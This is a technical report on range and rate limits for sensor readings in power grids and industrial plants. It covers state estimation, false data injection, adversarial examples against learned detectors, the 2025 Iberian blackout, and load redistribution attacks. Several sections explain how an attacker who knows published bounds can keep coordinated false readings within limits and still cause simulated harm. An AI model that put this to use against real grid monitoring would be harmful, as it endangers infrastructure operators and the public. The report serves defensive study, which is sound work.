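# Physical-plausibility limits on manipulated sensor data: what they detect, what they allow, and how far they protect learned estimators

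## Sensor readings, state estimation and false data

Power grids, water treatment works and many factories are cyber-physical systems, in which computers run a physical process through sensors, which measure it, and actuators, which change it. Operators rarely observe the process directly. They rely on readings, each of which is one value that one sensor reported at one time, and a false reading can lead them or their software to operate equipment wrongly. Physics limits which readings are plausible. A voltage has to lie within a certain band, the currents entering a junction have to equal the currents leaving it, and the level in a tank can only change so fast. Engineers build these limits into automatic checks, mostly to catch broken sensors. Detecting readings that someone has altered on purpose is a different problem, and the growing use of neural networks to interpret readings complicates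 it.

### From the sensor to the control room

*ConAML* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2020), a paper on machine learning in cyber-physical systems, models such a system as sensors, actuators, a communication network and a control centre. Sensor readings travel over the network to a gateway, where software checks them against rules that human experts wrote from their knowledge of the plant. The software drops any reading that breaks a rule and passes the rest to the control centre. For example, where a wire splits in two, the current measured before the split must equal the sum of the two currents measured after it. Where a water pipe branches, the upstream meter must show more than the sum of the two downstream meters.

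PJM (2025), which runs the high-voltage grid across much of the eastern United States, describes a fuller version of this route in its *Control Center and Data Exchange Requirements*. Companies that own lines and power stations send their data to a central energy management system, and a front-end processor handles the direct links to individual generators and smaller control centres. A companion manual, *Energy Management System Model Updates and Quality Assurance* (PJM, 2026), generally requires the voltage at every bus (a point where lines, generators and consumers connect) of 69 kilovolts and above, the power flowing through the main lines and transformers, the output of nearly every generator, and whether each circuit breaker is open or closed. Excluding the breaker states, this comes to about 51,000 values. A few are wrong on any ordinary day, and one test for putting a new version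 of the grid model into service is that no more than 25 should be bad.

Four quantities recur in this report. Grid current alternates, so the voltage at a bus is a wave, and two numbers describe it. The voltage magnitude is the size of the wave. Engineers usually give it per unit, meaning as a fraction of the nominal value, so 338 kilovolts on equipment rated for 345 is 0.98 per unit. The phase angle is how far the wave runs ahead of or behind the wave at a chosen reference bus. The power injection at a bus is its generation minus its consumption. It has a real part, in megawatts, which does useful work, and a reactive part, in megavars, which flows back and forth between the grid and the equipment in each cycle.

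Phase angles are the least intuitive of these and matter a great deal, because differences in angle drive the flow of real power. On a line with negligible resistance, the power from bus *i* to bus *j* is

P = Vᵢ Vⱼ sin(θᵢ − θⱼ) / X

where V is voltage magnitude, θ is phase angle and X is a property of the line called its reactance. Take two buses at 1.0 per unit and a reactance of 0.1 per unit. An angle difference of just under three degrees then moves about 0.5 per unit of power, or 50 megawatts if the nominal power is 100. Ordinary meters do not record angles. Special instruments called phasor measurement units do, by timing the wave against a shared clock such as GPS, but most grids have them at only some of their buses. The control centre has to work out the rest.

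### State estimation

State estimation computes the voltage magnitude and angle at every bus in a grid from many noisy readings. These magnitudes and angles are the state of the grid, and every flow and injection can be calculated from them and the electrical properties of the lines. A grid with *n* buses has 2*n* − 1 unknowns (Azam, Vanin and colleagues, 2026, *Hard-Constrained Probabilistic Factor Graph Neural Network for Distribution System State Estimation*). These are *n* magnitudes and *n* − 1 angles, because the angle at the reference bus is zero by definition. The 14-bus grid that researchers often use as a small test case therefore has 27 unknowns.

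The standard model is one line long:

z = h(x) + e

Here z is the list of readings that arrived, x is the unknown state, and h is a set of formulas, one per reading, that give the value each meter would show if the grid were in state x and the meter were perfect. The last term, e, is the measurement error. The estimator looks for the x that makes h(x) fit z best. In the classical method, weighted least squares, "best" means the smallest value of

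Σ (zᵢ − hᵢ(x))² / σᵢ²

where σᵢ is the typical error of meter *i*, so a precise meter counts for more than a poor one. Because h contains products of voltages and sines of angles, no direct formula gives the answer. The software guesses a state, sees how far the implied readings are from the real ones, corrects the guess and repeats until the corrections become negligible. Engineers sometimes avoid the repetition with what they call the DC model, which leaves out reactive power and voltage magnitudes and treats flows as proportional to angle differences. It is faster and less accurate, and much of the research on false data uses it.

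At PJM the estimator runs every minute and reaches a solution in well over 98% of its runs. Dispatchers see the results on substation diagrams. Nearly every minute, a second program starts from the estimate and simulates thousands of possible equipment failures to find which ones the grid could not withstand. Dispatchers act on that list, for instance by raising the output of one generator so that the loss of another would do no harm. An error in the estimate therefore affects every simulation.

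Power grids have many more sensor readings than unknowns. *Examining the rank of Semi-definite Programming for Power System State Estimation* (2018) gives two reasons: the readings have to determine the voltage at every bus, and some of them will be bad or missing. The surplus helps expose errors. Suppose one line feeds a junction, two lines leave it, and each has a current meter. The incoming current is the sum of the other two, so there are three readings for two unknowns. Readings of 100, 60 and 40 amperes agree. If the first meter breaks and shows 130, the readings contradict each other, so one must be wrong, but three readings aren't enough to tell which. Without the first meter, the other two could show any values without contradiction.

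*Measurement placement in electric power transmission and distribution grids* (2021), a review, calls a reading without this kind of backup a critical measurement. A state estimator cannot detect an error in such a reading, so grid operators try to avoid critical measurements in important places. ERCOT's *State Estimator and Telemetry Standards* (2017), which govern the Texas grid, let the operator require enough meters at a substation to keep a flow observable after the loss of any one pair of real and reactive power readings. The residual test, which flags readings that no physically possible grid state explains within noise, depends entirely on such spare readings.

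The surplus of measurements exists mostly in the high-voltage transmission grid. The distribution networks that carry power on to homes and shops have few meters. The usual remedy, described by Azam and colleagues, is to fill the gaps with pseudo-measurements, which are estimates of consumption from historical data or forecasts. These make the equations solvable, but when an estimate and a meter disagree, the estimate is more likely to be wrong. A false reading is therefore presumably harder to detect in a distribution network than in a transmission grid.

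### Learned detectors and learned estimators

Neural networks and other trained models enter this chain at two places. One is the learned detector, which labels readings as normal or suspicious. Zografopoulos, Largman and colleagues (2026), in *Technical Report on Resilient and Secure Large-Scale Energy Internet Systems*, describe two main ways of building one. The first is to train a classifier on labelled examples of normal operation and of attacks, though it may well miss attacks unlike the examples. The second is to train an autoencoder, a network that compresses a set of readings into a short code and then rebuilds the readings from the code. Utilities have plenty of normal data and very few recorded attacks, which favours the autoencoder because it can be trained on normal data alone. It then rebuilds normal readings well, and a large rebuilding error counts as a sign of trouble. Such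 a model can detect a broken relation between readings that each look normal on their own, without anyone having written a rule for it.

A learned estimator replaces the calculation of the state with a model that engineers train offline on many pairs of readings and states. In service, it turns readings into voltages and angles in one pass, without repeated guessing and correcting. Operators have two reasons to want this, reliability and speed. According to Silva Saravia's *Linear State Estimator Deployment* (2022), the conventional iterative method is known for failing to converge when the grid is under critical stress, which is when operators need it most. Phasor measurement units deliver around 30 samples a second, and a conventional estimate once a minute leaves nearly all of them unused.

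The speed gains from neural models can be useful but far smaller than the thousandfold gains that papers on large grids tend to claim. *Evaluating Physics-Informed Graph Neural Networks for Robust Power Flow Prediction* (2025) reports timings for a closely related task, computing voltages from known injections on small distribution grids. In the median case, the simpler of two neural models was about 9.6 times faster than the classical iterative method and the more elaborate one 2.4 times faster, though the classical timings include some set-up work. Silva Saravia's own answer to slow convergence was a linear estimator rather than a neural network. It uses phasor measurements and always returns an answer.

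A drawback of learned estimators is that their output depends on what their training has made likely, whereas a classical estimate is calculated from the power equations. *Power System Robust State Estimation As a Layer* (Ding, Shi and colleagues, 2025) points out that a trained network can be accurate on average and still return states that do not fit the physics. One response is to use physics-informed networks, such as those in *Robust Power System State Estimation using Physics-Informed Neural Networks* (2025), whose training also penalises outputs that violate the power equations.

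### False data and adversarial examples

False data injection means replacing genuine readings with false ones chosen by an attacker. Liu, Ning and Reiter introduced it as a class of attack in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids* (2011), the first version of which appeared at a security conference in 2009. Their main finding was that an attacker who knows the grid's current configuration and controls suitable meters can choose false readings that agree with one another. The methods then in use for catching bad readings all relied on errors producing visible disagreement.

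The paper acknowledges that the attack is hard to carry out. The attacker needs the grid's current configuration, which changes often with maintenance and breakdowns and which normally only the control centre has. Many of the meters are in guarded substations. The demonstration used the DC model in simulation, and the paper notes that experienced operators might notice something odd. Getting false readings past a linearised estimator is much easier than misleading a control room. Still, the demonstration shows that readings can agree with one another and be false.

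Adversarial examples come from image recognition. *Vulnerability of Machine Learning Approaches Applied in IoT-based Smart Grid* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes them as inputs that stay close to the original values yet make a trained model give an unexpected output. If f is the model and z the genuine input, the adversarial example is z + r, where r is a small change such that f(z + r) ≠ f(z). In a picture, the change can be too slight for a person to notice and still make the model assign the wrong class.

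False data injection and adversarial examples are easy to confuse because both end with altered readings at the control centre. In false data injection, the readings misrepresent the grid, so an estimator that works exactly as designed can still give a wrong state. Replacing it with another correct estimator would not help. An adversarial example exploits a quirk of a particular trained model. The altered readings may describe the grid almost correctly, and a careful engineer would reach the right conclusion from them, but the model does not. Replacing the model might well help, although Li and colleagues note that an example made for one network often works on another. One manipulation can also be both. Zografopoulos and colleagues describe studies in which false data that already passed the residual test was changed further so that a learned detector missed it too.

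Sensor data differ from images in ways that affect how far results carry over between them. Zhang and colleagues observe that any pixel can take any value regardless of its neighbours, while power readings depend on one another through physical laws. Power readings also change gradually, because heavy machinery has inertia. But their normal range shifts with season and schedule, so it is harder to set fixed limits for them than for a pixel, which always lies between 0 and 255.

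### What the attacker can reach

Every published test rests on assumptions about the attacker, and those of Li and colleagues are fairly typical. Their attacker controls only some of the sensors and can neither see nor change the readings of the others. The attacker has no access to the trained model or its training data but has similar historical data, and knows the linear relations among the controlled readings, such as the rule that the currents at a junction must balance. The attacker must also finish the work within one sampling period, which is a few seconds for ordinary grid telemetry.

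Zhang and colleagues state the same constraints as conditions for success. The alteration must get past human inspection and the automatic checks, be ready in time, and obey the physical laws and limits of the grid. It must also have some effect on operation, because a model error without consequences is pointless.

Studies differ in what they assume the attacker knows. Li and colleagues criticise earlier work for letting the attacker read every sensor, but they assume their own attacker already knows the physical relations. Liu, Ning and Reiter gave theirs the whole grid configuration. A check that fails against a very well-informed attacker may still work against an ordinary one, and it is just as easy to overrate a detector because the test attacker was clumsy. Among real intrusions, the 2015 and 2016 attacks on the Ukrainian grid, which Zografopoulos and colleagues cite, proved that outsiders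 can get into a grid's systems and cut the power, but they are not evidence that anyone has steered a state estimator with false readings.

Any physical limit on sensor data raises three questions. Which false readings does it rule out? Does it expose manipulation, or only force the false values to be plausible? Does it make a trained model that uses those readings harder to mislead?

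## How range limits on readings are set and enforced

A range limit is the simplest physical check on sensor data. Software compares a reading, or a quantity calculated from several readings, with a lower and an upper bound, without needing a model of the rest of the plant. Engineers must decide where to set the bounds and what happens to a reading outside them, and most problems with range limits come from those two decisions.

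### Accept, flag, discard or replace

A range check accepts a reading z if L ≤ z ≤ U, where L and U are the bounds. If the reading fails, the software may still pass it on with a flag so that a person or a later program can decide how to treat it. The software may instead discard the reading, which leaves a gap, or replace it with the last accepted value, an estimate, or a number that an operator types in. Replacement keeps programs that require a complete set of inputs running, but it is the riskiest choice because a frozen value on a screen looks the same as a steady measurement.

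IEC 61850, the international standard for communication inside electrical substations, has codes for most of these outcomes. Each measured value has a quality label of good, questionable or invalid, which can include a reason. "Overflow" means the value is too large for the device to represent, and "out of range" means it is beyond a preset bound. Another field records whether the value came from the process or was substituted. The standard allows an out-of-range value to be marked either questionable or invalid, so two products can label the same reading differently.

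### Impossible values, instrument spans and operating ranges

Some readings are physically impossible, such as a negative voltage magnitude or a negative water depth in a tank. The limits have to suit the quantity, because some quantities can be negative. A negative power flow means that power is running the other way, and a solar farm's output is slightly negative when it draws electricity at night.

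Physics sets some upper bounds too. The real power on a line depends on the sine of the angle difference between its ends, and a sine never exceeds 1. A line with a reactance of 0.1 per unit between two buses at 1.0 per unit therefore cannot carry a steady flow above 10 per unit, or 1,000 megawatts if the nominal power is 100 megawatts. A reading of 1,200 megawatts on that line must be wrong. Bounds like this never reject a true reading as long as the model of the line is right, but they are very wide, because operators keep flows far below the theoretical maximum.

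The instrument's span, the interval that a sensor can measure and transmit, gives a narrower bound. Many industrial transmitters send their reading as a current between 4 and 20 milliamperes. The scale starts at 4 rather than 0 so that a cut wire, which carries no current, is not mistaken for a reading at the bottom of the scale. Under a convention of NAMUR, a users' association in the process industries, a current of 3.6 milliamperes or less, or 21 or more, indicates a fault in the instrument. A reading within the span can still be wrong. For example, a voltage meter with a scale that stops at 1.2 per unit shows 1.2 for any higher voltage, so a reading of exactly 1.2 is suspect even though it is within the span.

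The operating range is the still narrower band in which operators keep a quantity in normal service. It depends on what customers' equipment tolerates, what insulation withstands and what regulators have agreed. A quantity can leave this range without breaking any physical law.

### Published voltage bands

Operating ranges for voltage are public. ANSI C84.1, the American standard for the voltage that utilities deliver to customers, defines a normal band, Range A, and a slightly wider Range B, which the voltage may enter for limited periods while the utility corrects the problem. EN 50160 is the European counterpart for public supply. For transmission, Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* gives 380 to 420 kilovolts as the harmonised European range for 400-kilovolt grids, though Spain allows more.

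| Band | Nominal | Limits | Per unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| ANSI C84.1, Range A | 120 V | 114–126 V | 0.95–1.05 |
| ANSI C84.1, Range B | 120 V | 110–127 V | 0.92–1.06 |
| EN 50160, 95% of ten-minute averages in a week | 230 V | 207–253 V | 0.90–1.10 |
| EN 50160, all ten-minute averages | 230 V | 195.5–253 V | 0.85–1.10 |
| Harmonised European transmission range | 400 kV | 380–420 kV | 0.95–1.05 |
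| Spanish transmission grid | 400 kV | 380–435 kV | 0.95–1.09 |
| Spanish transmission grid | 220 kV | 205–245 kV | 0.93–1.11 |

A per-unit band is converted to kilovolts by multiplying it by the nominal voltage, so a band of 0.95 to 1.05 on a 400-kilovolt line runs from 380 to 420 kilovolts. The same per-unit figure corresponds to different voltages in different parts of a grid. Bialek (2026), in *The 2025 Iberian Blackout*, gives the example of 0.9 per unit, which is 360 kilovolts on a 400-kilovolt line and 9.9 kilovolts on an 11-kilovolt one. A wrong nominal value in a database therefore shifts every bound that depends on it.

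The European supply standard, EN 50160, allows exceptions to its voltage limits. A week has 1,008 ten-minute intervals, and the average voltage can fall below 207 volts in up to 50 of them without breaching the standard. Averaging also hides short events. A voltage 20% too high for one second raises a ten-minute average by only about 0.03%. A standard for ten-minute averages is therefore a poor guide to legitimate readings from a meter that reports every few seconds.

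Operating ranges depend partly on national convention. The upper limit on the 400-kilovolt grid is 420 kilovolts in Portugal and 435 in Spain, so a reading of 428 violates the limit only in Portugal.

### Screening before state estimation

Control centres usually screen readings before the state estimator runs. They remove readings that can be rejected without a grid model, such as a negative voltage magnitude, a flow many times the line's rating, or a value that has stopped updating. They also check for simple contradictions, such as a reading of 80 megawatts on a line whose breaker is reported open. Here, either the flow or the breaker state is wrong, and the software has to determine which before it builds the network model.

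Range checks come before state estimation because weighted least squares squares each reading's misfit, which lets one gross error dominate the result. Suppose a scaling fault turns 400 kilovolts into 4,000, so that the reading is off by 9 per unit. If the meter's typical error is 0.004 per unit, the faulty reading would add (9 / 0.004)², or about five million, to a sum in which an ordinary reading contributes around one. The estimator would pull the whole solution towards the faulty reading, or fail to converge. The residual test could in principle catch such an error afterwards, but it needs a usable solution first.

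Range limits are good at catching broken meters, which often produce implausible values. An intruder has no reason to send such a value except to get the reading discarded.

### Limits on speed and duration

A value can be plausible on its own but implausible given the value before it. Industrial plants apply this idea in their programmable logic controllers (PLCs), the small rugged computers that start pumps and move valves. *Secure PLC Coding Practices* (2021), a list of 20 recommendations for PLC programmers, includes several that amount to range limits in space or time.

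Under Practice 8, as *Secure PLC programming* summarises it, the operator's screen should accept only values in a valid range, and the controller should check them again. A limit on the screen alone does not stop a value that reaches the controller by another route. Practice 11 recommends fitting a process with enough instruments to compare different measurements. SEQRED, a security company, notes that the comparison can either stop wrong measurements from entering the program or mark them for later action, and links it to the input-validation requirement in ISA 62443, a family of security standards for industrial control.

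Under Practice 12, programmers should set a timer to the duration that an operation physically takes and raise an alert when the operation deviates from it or is unexpectedly inactive. Inst Tools' *#12 PLC Best Practices* points out that the alarm should work in both directions, since finishing too quickly is as suspicious as taking too long. If a large valve needs 20 seconds to close and its sensor shows "closed" after one second, something is wrong with the valve, the sensor or the message.

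For a tank, the limit follows from the geometry. The level can rise no faster than

r = Q / A

where Q is the greatest possible inflow and A is the area of the tank's base. With an inflow of 50 litres a second and a base of 10 square metres, r is 5 millimetres a second, so filling 3 metres takes at least ten minutes. A jump of 30 centimetres between two readings a second apart cannot be real.

Sensor noise makes the check less precise over short intervals. If the level sensor's readings fluctuate by 5 millimetres, the real rise in one second is no larger than the noise, and a limit that doesn't allow for noise would constantly raise false alarms. Over a minute, the level can rise by up to 300 millimetres while the noise is still 5, so the check is much more precise but takes a minute. Statistical tests over time refine this trade-off between precision and delay.

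Programmers have been slow to adopt such checks. The International Society of Automation (ISA) describes a common excuse, that a controller's inputs come from a physical process and so must stay within a certain range. Although the water in the tank does stay within physical limits, someone may change the reading before it reaches the controller.

Rate limits are harder to set for grid voltage than for a tank, because switching a line or losing a generator can change the voltage in a single step. In the week before the Iberian blackout, the voltage at a 400-kilovolt substation in western Spain rose and fell by tens of kilovolts within a few minutes on two days. A rate limit based on quiet weeks might well have rejected these genuine readings.

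### The Iberian blackout of 28 April 2025

The blackout that cut off Spain and Portugal is the clearest recent example of why operators need to see values outside the operating range. According to *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026), by ENTSO-E, the association of European transmission operators, it was the first blackout on the European system caused by excessive voltage. Nothing in the official account involves falsified readings.

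Solar and wind plants in southern Spain were absorbing reactive power in proportion to their output, which held the voltage down. When they cut output or disconnected, they absorbed less, the voltage rose, and more plants disconnected to protect themselves. Power Magazine reports that voltages had settled below 420 kilovolts by 12:32. At 12:32:57 a transformer near Granada tripped, disconnecting 355 megawatts of generation. Another 727 megawatts disconnected in Badajoz at 12:33:16, and 928 megawatts across several provinces in the following two seconds. By 12:33:24 the peninsula had lost its last link to the rest of Europe.

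If a control centre had used the harmonised operating range of 380 to 420 kilovolts as its validity range, its software would have begun discarding readings in the final minute or so, starting with the worst-affected substations. If it had replaced each discarded reading with the last accepted value, the screens would have shown steady voltages just under 420 kilovolts while the grid was collapsing. The state estimator would not have made up for this, because an estimator that runs once a minute, as PJM's does, could have produced at most one solution in the 27 seconds between the Granada trip and the final separation.

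The affected readings would not have been rare, either. *Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026), which the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) wrote and the utilities Iberdrola and Endesa paid for, found that voltages at many points of the Spanish grid rose above the normal range into the emergency range that morning. It also describes repeated breaches of voltage limits in earlier years. The Spanish government's inquiry concluded that transmission voltages seemed to have stayed within the permitted 380 to 435 kilovolts until 12:30. EPRI probably counted the upper part of that permitted range as an emergency, which would make the two findings compatible.

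Widening a limit does not always make it clear whether a reading broke it. Modern Power Systems, a trade magazine, reports that the voltage on the 400-kilovolt grid was 435.4 kilovolts when the first Badajoz substation tripped, whereas Bialek writes that Spanish transmission voltages stayed below the 435-kilovolt limit until 12:33:18. The investigators caution that the 435.4 figure may already include some effect of the trip, because a phasor measurement unit calculates each value from a short stretch of the wave. The excess of 0.4 kilovolts, about a tenth of a percent, is too small to tell whether the voltage passed the limit before the trip or because of it.

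Duration thresholds are a sensible way to suppress false alarms from brief spikes, but they can also hide an event. The blog post *Informe final sobre el apagón* (2026) reproduces a chapter of the final report that applies European operators' common incident scale to the blackout. The scale counts a voltage violation only after more than 30 seconds. The voltage in Spain was above 1.1 per unit, or 440 kilovolts, for 16 seconds, so the overvoltage that helped bring down two countries' grids did not count as a violation.

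### The cost of bounds that are too tight or too loose

The blackout also provides evidence of the harm tight bounds can do, though from protective equipment rather than data screening. An overvoltage relay is a range limit that disconnects the plant when voltage exceeds it. Spanish rules required generators to stay connected up to 435 or 440 kilovolts, depending on when they entered service. Power Magazine reports that the expert panel found relays with thresholds below the required level, and some that acted instantly, without the delay that would have let a short spike pass. Those plants disconnected when the grid needed them. Data screening with overly tight bounds makes the same error of treating an unusual value as an unacceptable one, though with milder consequences.

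Ordinary measurement error causes range checks to reject some valid readings. If a bus is truly at 1.05 per unit, the top of its operating range, and the validity range also ends there, the check rejects about half of a meter's readings. For a meter with a typical error of 0.004 per unit, moving the bound out by three typical errors, to 1.062 per unit (424.8 kilovolts on a 400-kilovolt grid), cuts the rejections to roughly one in a thousand. This margin only covers noise at a voltage that operators regard as normal, so the bound has to be much further out to accept readings taken during a real emergency.

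PJM's estimator works with about 51,000 values, so mistakenly rejecting even one in a thousand would remove about 51 in every run. Each lost reading also reduces the redundancy that the residual test needs to detect other errors. In a real overvoltage, the losses would cluster because neighbouring meters would exceed the bound together.

The largest error that one false reading can introduce without being rejected is the distance from the true value to the farther bound. For a true voltage of 400 kilovolts and a validity range of 0.8 to 1.2 per unit, that is 80 kilovolts in either direction. Moving the bounds outward to avoid rejecting true readings increases this maximum error by the same amount.

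Operators can ease the conflict by giving the two ranges different consequences. A reading outside the operating range raises an alarm and stays in use, and only a reading outside the much wider validity range is removed. The alarm then leaves someone to judge whether the overvoltage is real, and other instruments can help. Bialek gives the reactive power on a line as approximately

Q = Vᵣ (Vₛ − Vᵣ) / X

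when the angle difference is small, with Vₛ the voltage at the sending end and Vᵣ at the receiving end. If one bus really were at 1.1 per unit and its neighbour at 1.0, a line with a reactance of 0.1 would carry about 100 megavars between them, again for a nominal power of 100. If the line's own meter shows almost nothing, at least one of the three readings is wrong. A range limit on the first bus alone could not have told a genuine 1.1 from a false one.

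### What official guidance recommends

*Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (Stouffer, Pease and colleagues, 2023), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology as SP 800-82, adapts the institute's general catalogue of security controls to equipment that runs physical processes. One control in that catalogue, information input validation, calls for checks that inputs match their specified format and content, including numerical range. Each organisation defines which inputs to check, and the control sets no bounds for any physical quantity. An operator who follows it must still determine whether a reading of 428 kilovolts, for example, is an error, an emergency or normal.

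Nine agencies from seven countries, with the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) listed first, published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025). It advises operators to set safe operating bounds for devices, partly to notice when an AI model has drifted, and to set thresholds at which a plant falls back from AI to conventional control. It also recommends that staff learn to check an AI system's output against other sources, including temperature and vibration sensors, voltage readings and their own senses.

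The agencies warn that false alarms distract operators and can lead to further mistakes, and they want owners to compare a system's false positives with the base rate of true ones. Range limits do poorly on this comparison. If 51 unmanipulated readings a minute fail a check and deliberate manipulation is rare, nearly every alarm will be false, and operators will learn to ignore the check.

Most of the bounds in the guidance apply to an AI system's outputs or a device's actions, rather than to input readings. The guidance lists adversarial inputs as a threat to include in planning but prescribes no test for detecting them. Its advice on alternative sensors comes closest to such a test, though how much a second sensor helps depends on how independent it is of the first. A technician reading a gauge on the tank provides an independent check, but two meters that report through the same gateway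 may not, because an intruder in the gateway could change both.

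## What a manipulated reading can still be inside the limits

A range limit restricts the value a meter can report, but it only loosely restricts the error in that value, because a person who controls the meter and knows the bounds can report anything between them. The bounds are easy to find, since standards bodies and grid operators publish the operating ranges for voltage.

### The room inside a voltage band

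A bus with a nominal voltage of 230 kilovolts might have an operating range of 0.95 to 1.05 per unit, or 218.5 to 241.5 kilovolts. If the true voltage is 0.96 per unit, or 220.8 kilovolts, an attacker can raise the reading to as much as 1.05 without triggering an alarm, an error of 0.09 per unit, or 20.7 kilovolts. The attacker can lower the reading by only 0.01 per unit, or 2.3 kilovolts. With the largest error, the bus appears to be at the top of its range when it is nearly at the bottom, and an operator who trusts the reading might lower the voltage.

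The limit protects even less when the true voltage has already left the band. If the bus sags to 0.93 per unit (213.9 kilovolts), a correct reading sets off the undervoltage alarm, but a manipulated reading of 1.00 does not, because the software checks only whether the reading is within the bounds.

| True voltage (per unit) | Largest error without an alarm (per unit) | In kilovolts | In typical meter errors |
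|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0.05 | 11.5 | 12.5 |
| 0.96 | 0.09 | 20.7 | 22.5 |
| 0.93 | 0.12 | 27.6 | 30 |

The last column assumes a meter with a typical error of 0.004 per unit, or 0.92 kilovolts on this bus. Noise from such a meter exceeds three typical errors, about 2.8 kilovolts, in only about three readings in a thousand, but the band leaves room for false readings that are off by many times that amount. Engineers can't narrow the band to the width of the noise, because it also has to fit the normal daily movement of the true voltage.

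If an attacker knows the bounds, passing the check is almost no evidence that a reading is genuine. Suppose the check accepts 999 of every 1,000 genuine readings and all of the attacker's false ones. If one reading in 10,000 is false, then about one in 9,990 accepted readings is false.

### Readings that pass separately but conflict

Range limits also apply to each reading separately, so they don't detect readings that conflict with each other. By Bialek's approximation, with a nominal power of 100 MVA, a line with a reactance of 0.1 per unit between buses with voltages of 1.05 and 0.95 per unit should carry about 95 megavars. If the line's meter shows 5 megavars, the three readings conflict, yet each is within its limits.

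The voltage limits accept any pair of voltages between 0.95 and 1.05. If the line meter is accurate to within 2 megavars, only about 4% of those pairs fit its reading. No upper and lower bounds on the individual voltages can isolate that 4%, because the fit depends on the difference between the two.

An attacker who controls all three meters can make them agree, so comparing them reveals nothing wrong. Much of the research on false data in power grids concerns coordinated readings like these. Researchers in this area use limits differently, assuming that the attacker will keep the false values within some distance of the true ones and then calculating how much harm is still possible.

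### Load redistribution

The best-known example is load redistribution, in which false readings make the load (the power consumers draw) look larger at some buses and smaller at others while the total stays the same. *Modeling Load Redistribution Attacks in Power Systems* (Yuan, Li and Ren, 2011) developed the concept and tested it on a 14-bus system.

The total has to stay the same because the control centre knows what the generators are producing and can easily check data about them. Zhang, Liu and Wu, in *Net Load Redistribution Attacks on Nodal Voltage Magnitude Estimation*, point out that a control centre can contact the control room of a large wind or solar farm. It has no comparable contact for a town's consumption.

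Researchers measure the size of the change by the load shift, the largest change at any bus as a percentage of the true load there. If Pᵢ is the true load at bus *i* and ΔPᵢ the false change, then

τ = maxᵢ |ΔPᵢ / Pᵢ| × 100%, with Σ ΔPᵢ = 0

Suppose two buses have loads of 300 and 100 megawatts and the cap on τ is 20%. The cap alone would let the reading for the larger load change by 60 megawatts and the reading for the smaller by 20. Because the total must not change, no more than 20 megawatts can appear to move between them.

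False loads do harm through the decisions based on them. A dispatch program uses the estimated loads to choose the cheapest generation that keeps every line within its limit. If the loads are wrong, it may order expensive generation to relieve a line that is not congested, or overload a line that appears lightly used. Yuan and colleagues separate immediate damage from delayed damage, which occurs when an unnoticed overload eventually trips a line. A follow-up, *Quantitative Analysis of Load Redistribution Attacks in Power Systems* (2012), develops the same distinction.

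### How simulated harm grows with the permitted shift

All the evidence on harm comes from test systems. The most detailed study is *N-1 Reliability Makes It Difficult for False Data Injection Attacks*, by Chu, Zhang and colleagues at Arizona State University (2020). They used a synthetic grid of 2,000 buses laid out over the map of Texas, and simulated the estimator, the dispatch program and the program that tests equipment failures. They assumed the attacker knew exactly how the control centre runs all three, which is an extreme advantage.

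The test grid followed the N-1 rule, which requires it to stay within its limits after losing any one component. Before any manipulation, 25 lines or transformers would each have come within 10% of their emergency limit after a specific outage. With a permitted load shift of 10%, false data could overload 8 of the 25, but only if the matching outage actually happened. The largest overload was about 11% above the emergency limit, which the simulation set 15% above the normal rating. With a permitted shift of 20%, the highest flow on the most closely studied line was even higher.

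Without an outage, the false data overloaded no branch in tests that targeted the five most heavily loaded branches and allowed shifts of up to 90%. *Vulnerability Assessment of N-1 Reliable Power Systems to False Data Injection Attacks* (2019), an earlier paper by the same four people, allowed shifts of up to 100% for the most heavily loaded branch. The attacker calculated that the flow would reach 102.29% of its limit, but the false data also produced 3,197 warnings and 24,773 limit violations in the control centre's own failure simulation, too many for any operator to overlook.

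A tight cap also makes an attack harder, because the attacker has to alter more loads to get a comparable effect. In one case with a 10% cap, the attacker had to control the meters at more than 800 of the 2,000 buses.

The two papers report largely the same experiments but draw different conclusions. In 2019 the researchers thought it plausible that a sophisticated attacker could cause the necessary outage or learn of one in advance. In 2020 they argued that an attacker able to cause outages would not need false data. The later argument seems stronger for deliberate outages than for accidental ones, because lines do fail on their own and an attacker could wait for a failure, though a longer wait would increase the chance of discovery.

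Much of the resilience in these tests comes from the N-1 margin, which exists to protect against equipment failure. *A Verifiable Framework for Cyber-Physical Attacks and Countermeasures* (Chu, Pinceti and colleagues, 2021) describes the protection against false data as a by-product. Where a test leaves the margin out, small load shifts can matter more. *Detecting Load Redistribution Attacks via Support Vector Models* (Chu, Kosut and Sankar, 2020) used a 30-bus system with a simpler dispatch program and no simulated outages. Among the manipulations its detector missed, the costliest raised operating costs by 8.17% with a load shift of only 2%, and the worst overload was 3.96%, at a shift of 3%. The paper calls both consequences minor, which is fair for the overload but understates the cost increase.

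Other simulations also show harm but provide little information about the cap. *Power System Reliability Evaluation Considering Load Redistribution Attacks* reports a non-negligible effect on long-term reliability in a standard test system. *Impact of Solar Integration on Grid Security* (2025) extends the idea to falsified solar generation data, which raised simulated costs most when solar output was high.

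### Whether control rooms enforce the cap

The usual reason for the cap is that somebody would notice a larger change. Pinceti, Sankar and Kosut (2022), in *Detection and Localization of Load Redistribution Attacks on Large-scale Systems*, argue that a big, sudden jump in any load would stand out to operators. They list maximum shifts from 10% to 50% in earlier studies, and the 50% comes from the 2011 paper that developed the concept. Their preprint, *Detection and Localization of Load Redistribution Attacks on Large Scale Systems* (2019), had given 20% as the accepted figure.

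The fivefold range suggests that researchers choose the figure themselves. Neither the Arizona State papers on harm nor those on detection attribute it to a control-room rule. Chu, Kosut and Sankar say they consider only shifts of up to 20% because larger ones are trivial to detect. *Joint Sensor Deployment and Physics-Informed Graph Transformer for Smart Grid Attack Detection* (2026) presents this choice as a fact about attackers, giving 20% as their "typical limit".

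A control room cannot enforce the cap as researchers define it, because they express the load shift as a percentage of the true load, which the control room doesn't know. It can compare an estimated load only with something it already has, such as the previous estimate or a forecast.

Both substitutes have weaknesses. Pinceti and colleagues note that detectors that look for sudden changes will largely miss a falsehood that grows slowly. Forecasts avoid that problem and can be accurate. Chu, Kosut and Sankar's load predictor had an average error of about 1% for most loads and about 2% for the hardest one, so a cap of 20% is at least ten times the ordinary error. However, their data came from whole supply zones of the PJM grid, where millions of separate decisions average out. The load on a bus that serves one steelworks is much harder to predict, and a 20% jump there may just be a furnace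 starting up.

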